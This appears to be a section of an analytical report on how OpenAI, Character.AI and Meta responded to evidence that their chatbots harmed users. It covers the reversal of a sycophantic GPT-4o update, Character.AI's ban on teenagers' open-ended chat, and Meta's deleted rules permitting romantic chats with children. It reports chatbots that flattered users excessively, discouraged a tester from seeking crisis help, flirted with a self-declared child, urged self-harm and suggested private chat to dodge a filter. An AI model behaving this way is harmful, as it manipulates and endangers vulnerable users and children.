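The testers' warnings are the fairest point from which to measure how fast OpenAI reversed this update, because they concerned the version it was about to release and the people deciding on the launch knew about them. The strength of those warnings is disputed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's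 tone, had found this version, called HH, too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never recorded it in the test results. But if the employees are right, "slightly off" understates what the company knew. OpenAI would then have launched the update despite a known fault, and withdrawn it over the same fault after little had changed except that the public had complained. Records that 42 states subpoenaed from OpenAI in June 2026 may settle the question, since the subpoena covers sycophancy among other matters, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

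The March emails concern a wider problem. Altman and other leaders received a wave of them from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to several lieutenants and asked them to investigate. The emails are not evidence against HH, which did not reach the public until late April, but they suggest that something was already wrong with earlier versions. OpenAI was poorly equipped to find out how wrong, because its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress. In terms of the four stages, evidence was probably accumulating in the company's logs well before anyone there knew about it.

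The internal discussions are the weakest evidence to start with. Any competent developer discusses how its product might go wrong, and treating every such discussion as evidence of harm would penalize companies for thinking ahead. But the discussions do show that OpenAI was familiar with the risk of sycophancy, which makes the lack of a launch test for it look worse.

### When the clock stops

It is also unclear when the lag ended, because the version OpenAI restored may itself have been too sycophantic. OpenAI told users that this version, released on 27 March and known internally as GG, gave "more balanced" responses. At its release, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had described it as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. But while the company was still working on fixes, Altman wrote on X that the "last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries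 report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery in five days but left a milder form in place. If the policy in question is GPT-4o's flattery in general, the change came in August, more than four months after GG's release, when the less validating GPT-5 became the default. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o after protests.

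It is unclear how much this delay hurt people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The newspaper did not sort the cases by model version, so the count does not show how much harm an earlier reversal would have prevented.

### Quick because careful, or quick because cheap

On a favourable reading, OpenAI behaved responsibly. It acted over a weekend and publicly explained itself twice within a week. Willison found the first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) to a good post-mortem of a system outage. OpenAI named the reward signal it suspected, described how it approves updates and admitted overruling its testers. It also gave up a version that had done well on the measures its product team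 cared about. A company interested only in daily use might have toned down the silliest replies and kept the rest.

The sceptical reading is that OpenAI moved fast because it gave up very little by doing so. An earlier version was ready, the most vocal users wanted the new one gone, and reporters were already looking into the story. A sincere company would almost certainly have reversed the update in those conditions, and so would one that cared only about its reputation. If the chances were 95% and 90% respectively, an observer who began 50% confident that OpenAI was sincere would end up about 51% confident, so the speed alone is very weak evidence of sincerity.

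OpenAI's other decisions are more informative because they involved trade-offs. Before the launch, its testers had doubts but the user data looked promising, and OpenAI went with the data. When it chose which version to restore, it accepted some flattery to keep better mathematics and coding. Neither decision proves bad faith, since users also benefit from better answers, but both fit the sceptical reading somewhat better. OpenAI's candid second explanation is evidence against that reading, because a company that only wanted the story to go away had little reason to volunteer that its own staff had been uneasy.

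But OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete. Three months later, Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification. It also asked who had approved the launch. The Times, not OpenAI, reported how much user return rates had influenced the choice of HH.

A less well-known reversal gives the favourable reading some support. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it. The reason it gave was a rise in content flags detected by its automated monitoring, rather than complaints from users. OpenAI can evidently reverse an update without a scandal when reversal is easy and it has a measure of the problem. In April it had no such measure for sycophancy, so users detected the problem instead.

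### Approval is not the same as choice

OpenAI gave the update to everyone as the new default and never argued that people should be free to choose a flattering chatbot. It later admitted that its release notes had told users too little about what had changed. It justified the launch by saying that the people who tried the update liked it. That is some evidence of what users want, but someone who gives a single answer a thumbs-up has not chosen a personality for months of use, and may not know that the button helps train the model.

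The April case therefore can't show whether OpenAI would abandon a principle of user choice when evidence counted against it, but it does show how much weight the company gave to users' approval when its own experts had doubts. OpenAI concluded afterwards that user feedback was critical to its decisions, but that the company was responsible for interpreting it correctly. If OpenAI defends a later feature by saying that users like it, critics can cite this conclusion and point out that, by the company's own account, users also liked HH.

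An earlier dispute inside OpenAI dealt more directly with user choice. In 2020, the company supplied the model behind Replika, an app for making AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The advocates of choice lost that argument, but OpenAI had no mass-market chatbot then, so it had much less to lose from a restriction than it would now.

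In 2025, OpenAI offered users more choice as part of the remedy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, promised several default personalities and more control over ChatGPT's behaviour, saying that one default could not suit 500 million people a week. Jang said some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-filled version and found it useful for brainstorming. Letting people choose is plainly the right answer for emojis, but a poorer one for flattery, which can distort the judgement of the people who enjoy it most. OpenAI limited its offer of control to what was "safe and feasible", which leaves open what it would do if large numbers of adults asked for the flattering version back.

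## How far Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats

Character.AI let teenagers keep having open-ended conversations with its characters for more than a year after a mother sued over her son's death. When it ended those conversations for teenagers, it took away far more than OpenAI did by undoing its flattering update. OpenAI could put back an older model within days, but Character.AI had nothing similar to fall back on because open-ended conversation is the main thing its app offers.

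*Extent* means how much of the harmful feature a change removes, for how many users, and how well the company enforces it. A ban that half of the intended users evade achieves roughly as much as a perfectly enforced rule that halves their use. It may achieve less, because the people most attached to a feature have the strongest reason to evade a ban. Suppose a hypothetical company blocks 90% of teenagers, but the other 10% accounted for 40% of the time teenagers spent chatting. If those users continue as before, the ban removes only 60% of that time.

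### A ladder of responses

A deployer can respond to evidence of harm in five main ways, which take away progressively more choice:

1. Warnings tell users about a risk and change nothing else.
2. Tools let users or their parents limit the feature, if they choose to.
3. Changed defaults alter what people get automatically, such as a milder model.
4. Exclusion takes the feature away from one group.
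5. Removal takes it away from everyone.

A stricter response is not always a better one. Removing a feature for everyone takes it from people it never hurt, and a warning may be enough for a well-informed adult. Teenagers are different because Mill's principle never covered children, so a company that believes in free choice can exclude them without contradicting itself. It may still have reasons to try something milder first, since a 17-year-old has nearly as good a claim to choose as an adult, and some teenagers may find the characters comforting.

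### From warnings to a ban

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google on 22 October 2024, about eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) on the defendants' motions to dismiss, she alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months of downloading it. She also alleged that his therapist, who did not know he was using it, blamed social media for his troubles. If she is right, a tool for parents would have helped only if his parents had known enough about the app to look for one.

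The safety measures that Character.AI announced the day Garcia sued included a response to messages with keywords related to suicide, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, and changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Over the next 13 months the company climbed most of the ladder:

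| Date | Measure | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Response to suicide-related keywords; limits on sexual content for minors; more moderation of characters | Warning and changed default |
| Late 2024 | Promise of a clearer disclaimer that chats are not real and a notice after an hour online | Warning |
| From late 2024 | Separate model for under-18s, promised and then launched | Changed default |
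| Launched with the teenage model | Parental controls | Tool |
| 29 October 2025 | Two-hour daily limit on chat for under-18s, to shrink over the following weeks | Partial exclusion |
| 25 November 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | Exclusion |

Character.AI designed the teenage model's stricter limits to prevent romantic or suggestive exchanges, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Parents can also see reports on their child's activity and time on the app, according to *Character.AI*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

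The company announced the ban 372 days after Garcia sued, and it took effect 27 days later. The 27-day delay is easier to justify than the 372 days before it, because cutting off a dependent teenager overnight could itself cause harm, and the shrinking daily limit gave users some time to adjust.

The lag can also be measured from other dates. By Moen's account of the dockets, parents in Texas sued in December 2024 and parents in Colorado in September 2025, respectively 324 and 44 days before the company announced the restrictions. The lag could also be measured from before Garcia sued. Anderson (2024), in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*, reports that the company referred to six months of investment in safety in its October 2024 announcement. This suggests that the lawsuit did not prompt all of the work, which is a point in the company's favor.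 But if staff had been working on safety since about April 2024, they presumably knew by then of something that needed fixing, and the lag becomes about a year and a half.

### How well the milder measures worked

Reporters soon found gaps in the early safeguards. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide shortly after Garcia sued. Many advertised skill in "suicide prevention" in their profiles but drew users into role-play that romanticized suicide. When Futurism's tester asked one character about getting human help, its replies discouraged the tester from contacting a crisis line, and the new keyword response did not reliably catch such conversations.

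A year later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism tested a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had logged more than 3,000 conversations. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the character kept flirting after the reporter, an adult, told it she was a child. A separate teenage model does not protect a child whose account gives an adult's age, and in this case telling the character directly did not help either. Character.AI later removed the character, along with several others the Bureau had flagged.

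These tests show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they did. The company had the conversation logs, so it could find that out much more easily than outsiders could. A deployer acting in good faith would measure what each restriction achieved and add a stricter one if it fell short. From outside, that behavior looks very much like that of a deployer that adds restrictions each time the publicity gets worse.

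The company's explanation for the ban helps somewhat to tell them apart. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes a statement in which the company said it had seen news reports and received questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter, and about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". It had weighed these along with feedback from safety experts and parents. The American Bazaar quotes the company as saying it did not take the step "lightly" but thought it right, given the questions people had raised about how teenagers should interact with the technology.

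Everything the company said had prompted the restriction came from outside the company. If open-ended chat might hurt teenagers even when content controls work perfectly, then better controls, which had been most of the company's response for a year, could never have settled the matter. The explanation did not depend on anything discovered in October 2025. Garcia's complaint had already described a boy who fell in love with a character and could not go a day without it, which concerns attachment as much as content. The company did not concede that its chats had hurt anyone. It described the question of harm as open, and caution about children requires acting before such a question is settled.

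### The users' right to listen

While adding safeguards, Character Technologies was also defending the app in court, where it made its clearest appeal to users' freedom. In a motion of 24 January 2025, it argued that the remedies Garcia wanted would infringe the free-speech rights of "millions of C.AI users" to take part in and receive conversations, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this an interesting choice. A publisher would normally claim its own right to publish, but the defence, as the court described it, relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's output.

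Judge Anne Conway ruled on the motions in May 2025. She first considered whether the company could assert its users' rights. People in American courts ordinarily have to assert their own rights. They may assert someone else's if they have a close relationship with that person and something hinders that person from doing so, and courts apply these conditions loosely to sellers. Conway cited a case in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that barred young men, but not young women of the same age, from buying weak beer. She found that Character Technologies was in a similar position and let it assert its users' rights.

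Under that ruling, the beer vendor had to show only that the law stopped young men from buying beer, not that the vendor cared about their equality. A company can make the same kind of argument for its users whether it respects them or just wants their business.

The second issue was whether the chatbot's output is speech. The defendants compared it with video game characters and social media posts, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot). Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, so the comparison helps the defendants only if chatbots communicate in a similar way. She also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform's owners still make an expressive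 choice when they leave the decision to an AI tool.

Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech at that stage, and left the question open for a fuller record. Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had said the company's language models are not speech. The free-speech group FIRE has criticized even the narrower ruling, describing her analysis as "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

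Conway let most of the suit go ahead, including claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case. At this stage a judge must treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so she did not decide whether the app had hurt anyone.

Conway's treatment of the app as a product was probably the part of her ruling that mattered most for the company's later behaviour. She separated ideas expressed in the app, which product liability law does not usually cover, from defects in its design, which it does. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. All of these could count as design defects. After May 2025, a company that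 let people of unconfirmed age talk freely to lifelike characters therefore had a good idea of which features could make it liable.

Five months later, Character.AI itself took open-ended chat away from teenagers. In January it had told the court that restricting the app would violate users' rights, but by October it was prepared to impose a severe restriction on a large group of them. This did not contradict its legal argument, because a right to receive speech without interference from the courts does not oblige any company to supply it. The company also had not claimed that teenagers in particular needed the app. But if it thought this access mattered a great deal to them, it would have been expected to explain why losing it was now acceptable. Character.AI did acknowledge that it was taking something away, and promised under-18s other ways to be creative.

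### Whether the ban kept teenagers out

On paper, the ban affects about 2 million people, or 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE. In a statement quoted in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*, the company described the policy as applying to under-18s in the US. Australia's regulator lists the same restriction without limiting it to the US, so the ban seems to apply more widely than the company described.

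The ban removes all open-ended chat for teenagers but not the whole app. They can still make videos, stories and streams with characters. They can also generate images and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The ban should reduce emotional reliance most, because a teenager is less likely to fall in love with a character that cannot answer freely. It does less to reduce exposure to sexual or violent material, which can appear in a story as easily as in a chat.

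Kentucky made this second complaint when it sued the company in January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Stories, a new feature open to under-18s, lets them create scenarios depicting explicit relationships and violence between characters. If so, the company replaced one source of harmful content with another. Character.AI replied that it was reviewing the allegations and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat.

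Enforcement is the weakest part of the ban. According to TechBriefly (2025), the company uses its own software and outside services such as Persona to establish a user's age, and may ask for a face scan or government identification if these are not enough. Its software relies partly on the type of character a person chooses to talk to. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban but immediately questioned the age checks. Six weeks after the ban took effect, Kentucky alleged that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false date of birth.

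Stricter checks would have a cost for adults. With 2 million teenagers and 18 million adults, suppose the software catches 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These error rates are invented, though one user in ten is about how often OpenAI's age prediction reportedly went wrong in testing. Then:

2,000,000 × 0.9 = 1,800,000 teenagers blocked, and 200,000 missed

18,000,000 × 0.05 = 900,000 adults flagged by mistake

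A third of the people flagged would be adults, who would have to show their face or an identity document to keep using an app that many people confide in. Making the software sensitive enough to catch the 200,000 teenagers it would miss would usually flag more adults too. A company that cares about adults' freedom therefore has a legitimate reason to accept missing some teenagers, but lying about a birthdate is so obvious a trick that a serious system should often catch it.

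The published tests do not settle how often minors still get past the ban. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a researcher who posed as a 12-year-old and got into a sexual exchange with a character supposedly aged 21. After the app filtered a message, the character suggested moving to a private chat. This is evidence against the ban only if the exchange took place after November 2025, since an earlier exchange would instead show why the app needed one. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026), the journalist Karandeep Singh Oberoi reports looking in October 2026 for the kind of encouragement to self-harm that Kentucky alleges and being unable to reproduce it. This is mildly reassuring about the characters, but one person's trial cannot rule out a rare failure, and it did not test the age checks.

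Researchers could run a better test cheaply. They could open a few hundred accounts, some with a child's age and others with a false adult age, chat as a 14-year-old would, and count how many accounts still had open-ended chat a week later. Repeating this every few months would also show whether enforcement was weakening.

### What Kentucky says the company knew

Kentucky was the first US state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state argues, in part, that the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, understood the dangers before they started the company. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model that Google declined to release to the public, citing safety. Kentucky alleges that they knew of these concerns and launched Character.AI in September 2022 without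 completing the safety work they had endorsed that February.

The state quotes Shazeer's interviews. In 2023 he said that large companies worry about products that "can say anything", and that a start-up could move faster. Earlier that year he had said the fun of building such a product was being able to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". Of the statements in the case made before anyone had sued, this comes closest to an appeal to user choice. But it reads more like enthusiasm for experiments than a principle about users' rights, and he made no exception for children.

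What the founders learned at Google is fairly weak evidence about Character.AI's later response, because it concerned a different model and general risks. Both founders had also returned to Google under a $2.7 billion licensing deal in August 2024, before Garcia sued, so other managers chose the safeguards and the ban. Google denies responsibility for the app and argued in the Garcia case that it neither made nor distributed it.

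In October 2026 Kentucky filed a version of its complaint without the earlier redactions and with more specific allegations. Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that characters sometimes advised users to hurt or starve themselves. The conversations date from 2025, after the company had announced its first safeguards. Kentucky alleges that some of the users were children but does not give every user's age. The state says that in March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre about a character that had mocked the user as a mentally ill "kid" and urged the user to die.

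If the email is genuine, it is the best evidence of what the company had been told and when, because it was specific and arrived more than seven months before the ban. It does not show that the company's managers knew about the complaint. An app with 20 million users gets a lot of mail, and a junior employee may have closed the complaint without passing it on. That would be a poor excuse, however, for a company that was already in court over a child's suicide and had promised to improve how it detected and responded to dangerous conversations. Such a complaint should have gone straight to whoever was responsible for keeping that promise.

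### Settlements and bankruptcy

No court will now decide whether Garcia's allegations were true, because the parties settled. They told the court of their agreement on 7 January 2026, the day before Kentucky sued. The judge dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the agreement in principle covered several families. Moen's review of the dockets describes a "global settlement" that a California court approved in July, and a final dismissal of Garcia's case on 15 October 2026. The terms are not on the docket, and the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech remains open.

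Three days before that dismissal, the company filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says the company hopes to sell itself under court supervision. If no suitable buyer appears, it will close the app. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Brinsa reports an offer of $10 million for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories.

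The sale puts the ban in doubt. Forty state attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case two days after it began. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes their concern that the restrictions on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. A buyer that wanted to increase the app's use would have an obvious reason to consider reversing them.

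### Conviction or legal exposure

Character.AI called the ban an "extraordinary" step and more "conservative" than what its peers had done. eWeek reports that its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, hoped it would raise the standard for everyone else. The claim holds up on the ladder of responses, since Meta at the time planned only a tool that let parents block its AI characters. EMARKETER contrasts the ban with the time limits and content restrictions that YouTube and Roblox use. But Character.AI also had more reason for caution, because its app consisted mostly of companions.

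Critics accept that the step was large but object to how the company arrived at it. Harrison Dupré describes its approach to safety as "deeply reactive". The law firm Morrison Foerster said the timing suggested a more pragmatic motive than concern for users, and joked that lawyers had "entered the chat". Nolan reports that Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but pointed out that the features that create dependence remained for adults.

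Jain's point matters for adults' safety, but applying stricter rules only to children is poor evidence that Character.AI is insincere. The same is true of OpenAI's separate version for teenagers. Character.AI would be more culpable if it knew that particular adults had become dependent and did nothing to help them.

Legal exposure could explain almost everything about the restrictions. The ban and the age checks dealt with the clearest of the design defects that Conway had allowed Garcia to pursue. By October 2025 the company also faced further suits from families and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It was also short of money. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that the company had been considering a sale or new funding, and a buyer would not want to inherit a growing number of claims by bereaved parents.

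The ban may have cost Character.AI little compared with its legal risk. If a hypothetical 2% of the 2 million affected users had paid for the $9.99 monthly subscription, the company would have lost about $4.8 million a year in fees. One large jury award over a child's death could exceed that. The estimate leaves out advertising and the teenagers who would have become paying adults, so the true loss was larger, but a company with no interest in its users' welfare could still have found the ban worthwhile.

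A near-total ban therefore does not prove that Character.AI was sincere, since a company that only feared the courts would probably have imposed one too. Its conduct in the year before the ban is better evidence. Character.AI had a specific and serious warning about children, for whom the argument from user choice is weakest, yet it relied for that year on measures that reporters could get past. This counts against the company, but not decisively, because managers who believed that a safer teenage model would work might have wanted to give it time. Their case would be stronger if they could show that they had tracked how well it was working.

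The bankruptcy offers further evidence, because the company could ask for a sale that requires the buyer to keep teenagers out of open-ended chat. This condition would probably lower the price, and managers may not be free to accept less while creditors are owed money. But no lawsuit requires the company to ask for it, and it would protect teenagers after the company had nothing left to gain from looking responsible.

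## What led Meta to change its internal chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters asked Meta about internal rules that let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Meta had deleted those passages by the time Reuters published its story on 14 August. It is harder to tell what prompted Character.AI's ban, because families, regulators and reporters had all pressed the company for a year before the announcement.

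A *trigger* is the event, such as an internal finding, a news report or a lawsuit, without which the policy would not have changed when it did. If the company would have changed the policy later anyway, the trigger explains only the timing. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the event, but outsiders can check how long the company kept the policy despite what it knew, and whether it also changed anything that nobody had asked about.

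What triggered Meta's change matters because the responsiveness test is based on the assumption that a rationalizing deployer will not change its policy unless forced to. A company shows some concern for people if it acts on learning that its product hurts them, but if it acts because the public is about to find out, it may be concerned only about the public's reaction.

### The passages Meta deleted

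Reuters had obtained a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters investigation. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Acceptable answers included ones that "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though the document stated that these were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

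The rules allowed a chatbot to praise a child's looks but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes another rule, which forbade describing sexual actions to a child during role-play.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He said the company's policies already prohibited sexual role-play between adults and minors, but admitted it had enforced them inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the revised text.

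"Erroneous" could mean that the passages misstated a policy that everyone at Meta understood differently. A lawyer who signs off on 200 pages may not study every example. But these passages set one limit for children under 13 and another for role-play, so somebody must have thought about where to set those limits. Alternatively, Stone may have meant that Meta now considered the policy wrong, in which case the company could have explained when and why it changed its mind.

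Meta kept some of the passages, so exposure did not force it to change everything. Reuters does not list those passages, but it also asked Meta about a rule that let the chatbot argue, on request, that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and another that let it write false stories about living people if it added a disclaimer. Meta had no comment on the examples of either kind of content. A sincere defender of user choice might well drop the rules about children and keep some of the others, since Mill's principle covers only adults, but a company that only wanted to avoid the most damaging headlines could easily have done the same.

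Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform that lets users post troubling material and a company whose own product writes it. She called the legal question unsettled but thought the moral difference was clear. Her distinction makes it harder to defend the surviving passages as a matter of freedom.

Deleting a paragraph from the guidelines does not by itself change how a chatbot behaves. Reuters gives no date for any retraining or new filter, so it is unclear when the change took effect for children using the chatbots.

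### How much a forced change reveals

Some invented numbers show why the trigger matters so much. Suppose that a deployer has evidence of harm that the public has not seen, and that an observer thinks it equally likely to be sincere or rationalizing. A sincere deployer would change its policy before any exposure with probability 0.7, and a rationalizing one with probability 0.2. If the deployer does change its policy at that stage, the observer's confidence that it is sincere should rise from 50% to

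0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 78%

After exposure nearly every company gives way. If the probabilities are then 0.95 for a sincere deployer and 0.8 for a rationalizing one, a change raises the observer's confidence only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 54%

Even 54% is too generous to a company that had the evidence all along, because the observer also knows that it did nothing until the exposure. Sincere deployers wait that long 30% of the time and rationalizing ones 80% of the time, so the wait is evidence against sincerity:

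| What the observer knows | Sincere : rationalizing | Confidence in sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer changed before exposure | 0.7 : 0.2 | 78% |
| It had no evidence before exposure, then changed | 0.95 : 0.8 | 54% |
| It had evidence and had not changed before exposure | 0.3 : 0.8 | 27% |
| It had evidence and changed only after exposure | 0.3 × 0.95 : 0.8 × 0.8 | 31% |

How to interpret Meta's conduct in August 2025 depends mostly on what the company knew before then. A quick change is very weak evidence of sincerity if Meta first heard of the problem from a reporter, and it hardly makes up for the delay if Meta had known for a long time.

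### What Meta knew before Reuters called

Some of the evidence was public before the Reuters investigation. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualized underage characters and engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, according to a later Reuters report carried by DZRH News, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Common Dreams notes that the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action issued an advisory about the chatbot's potential harms to children at about the same time, four months before the investigation.

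Meta had had good reason since April to think that children could have sexual conversations with its chatbots. Whatever else it did about these warnings, the passages were still in its rules in August. It deleted them within two weeks of Reuters' questions, probably because Reuters had the rules themselves, with the names of the departments that had approved them. When reporters catch a chatbot misbehaving, a company can say that the chatbot broke the rules. Meta could no longer say that, and it knew the public would soon learn that it had permitted romantic conversations with children.

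Staff had objected much earlier. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram, and obtained internal emails and messages through the case. A filing that became public on 26 January 2026 quotes some of them. In January 2024, around the time the companion chatbots came out, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create underage characters for romance. He did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

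The messages suggest that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, partly agreed with them. In February 2024 an employee relayed his view that adults should not have romances with underage characters, and that the chatbots should not have "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. But in March two employees wrote to each other that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s could use.

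These documents make it hard to accept that the passages were simply a mistake, at least where they applied to teenagers. The 2025 rules broadly barred explicit talk while allowing romance, which is roughly what the employees had described a year earlier. The messages don't show similar support for romantic talk with much younger children, and nothing in them suggests that Zuckerberg had approved it.

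Meta says that New Mexico cherry-picked the documents to give a flawed picture. Stone argued that even this selection shows Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. The filing contains no messages or memos by Zuckerberg, and employees who lose an argument sometimes exaggerate how firmly the boss opposed them. These are good reasons to be cautious about Zuckerberg's own views, but they cast less doubt on the conclusion that senior safety staff had put their worries in writing about 19 months before Meta deleted the passages.

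The staff's worries in January 2024 were not yet evidence of harm, though, and the chatbots had hardly any record to examine. It would be unfair to treat every internal objection as proof that the company knew, which is also why OpenAI's early discussions of sycophancy were a poor starting point for measuring its delay. By April 2025 some of what Meta's staff feared had happened, and the Journal had reported it. Meta's delay from that point was about four months.

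Another email in the filing shows a weakness in the test. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, thought sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to "be known for" this, and mentioned the "inevitable societal backlash" in passing. If Meta had tightened its rules because of that email, outsiders would have seen no lawsuit or news story behind the change and counted it as unforced, even though fear of exposure would have been part of the reason. Companies with capable lawyers and press officers anticipate scandals, so a rationalizing deployer may well change its policy before any visible pressure forces it to.

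### Choice and non-censorship

Meta kept its guidelines secret from users, but the New Mexico documents show that user choice came up in internal discussions. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg believed that the "narrative should be framed around ... general principles of choice and non-censorship". The summary also says he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about topics such as sex.

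The word "narrative" hints at rationalization, because people usually talk about framing a narrative when they have settled on a policy and need a way to present it. But the word may be the note-taker's and not Zuckerberg's, and executives who sincerely believe in a principle still discuss how to explain it. The summary also applies the principle to adults, where it is most defensible. OpenAI later publicly defended erotica for adults on much the same ground.

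The reported decision on parental controls is harder to reconcile with a belief in choice. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who said that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, and that the AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". Such a control would have given parents a new option without restricting adults who wanted racier conversations.

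Meta could argue that a control for parents takes a choice away from the teenager, and a 17-year-old may have good reasons to ask a chatbot about things that are none of a parent's business. Meta may also have planned to add controls later, once the product was established. The published messages do not include Zuckerberg's reasons. But if the reason was older teenagers' privacy, Meta could have offered the control only for younger ones, just as Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to block explicit conversations specifically for younger teenagers.

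### What Meta changed afterwards

Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta that it had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public, which he took as evidence that the company has no regard for child safety. Meta says it deleted the rules in question slightly earlier, after Reuters sent questions but before the story ran. The difference matters little to what prompted the change, because Meta would have known from questions about a leaked document that a story was coming. But the timing does not establish Markey's conclusion, since a company that cared somewhat about children and more about growth could have acted the same way.

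Over the following months, besides deleting the passages, Meta added new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots, and by October it was planning a tool that would let parents block its AI characters. The staff had reportedly asked for something similar in March 2024, 19 months earlier.

Meta took a bigger step on 23 January 2026, when it announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters in the "coming weeks", until it had an updated version ready. Fine Day Radio reports that the pause covered anyone who had given a minor's date of birth, as well as people who said they were adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers, based on its age prediction software. Teenagers could still use Meta's general AI assistant, which the leaked rules had also covered.

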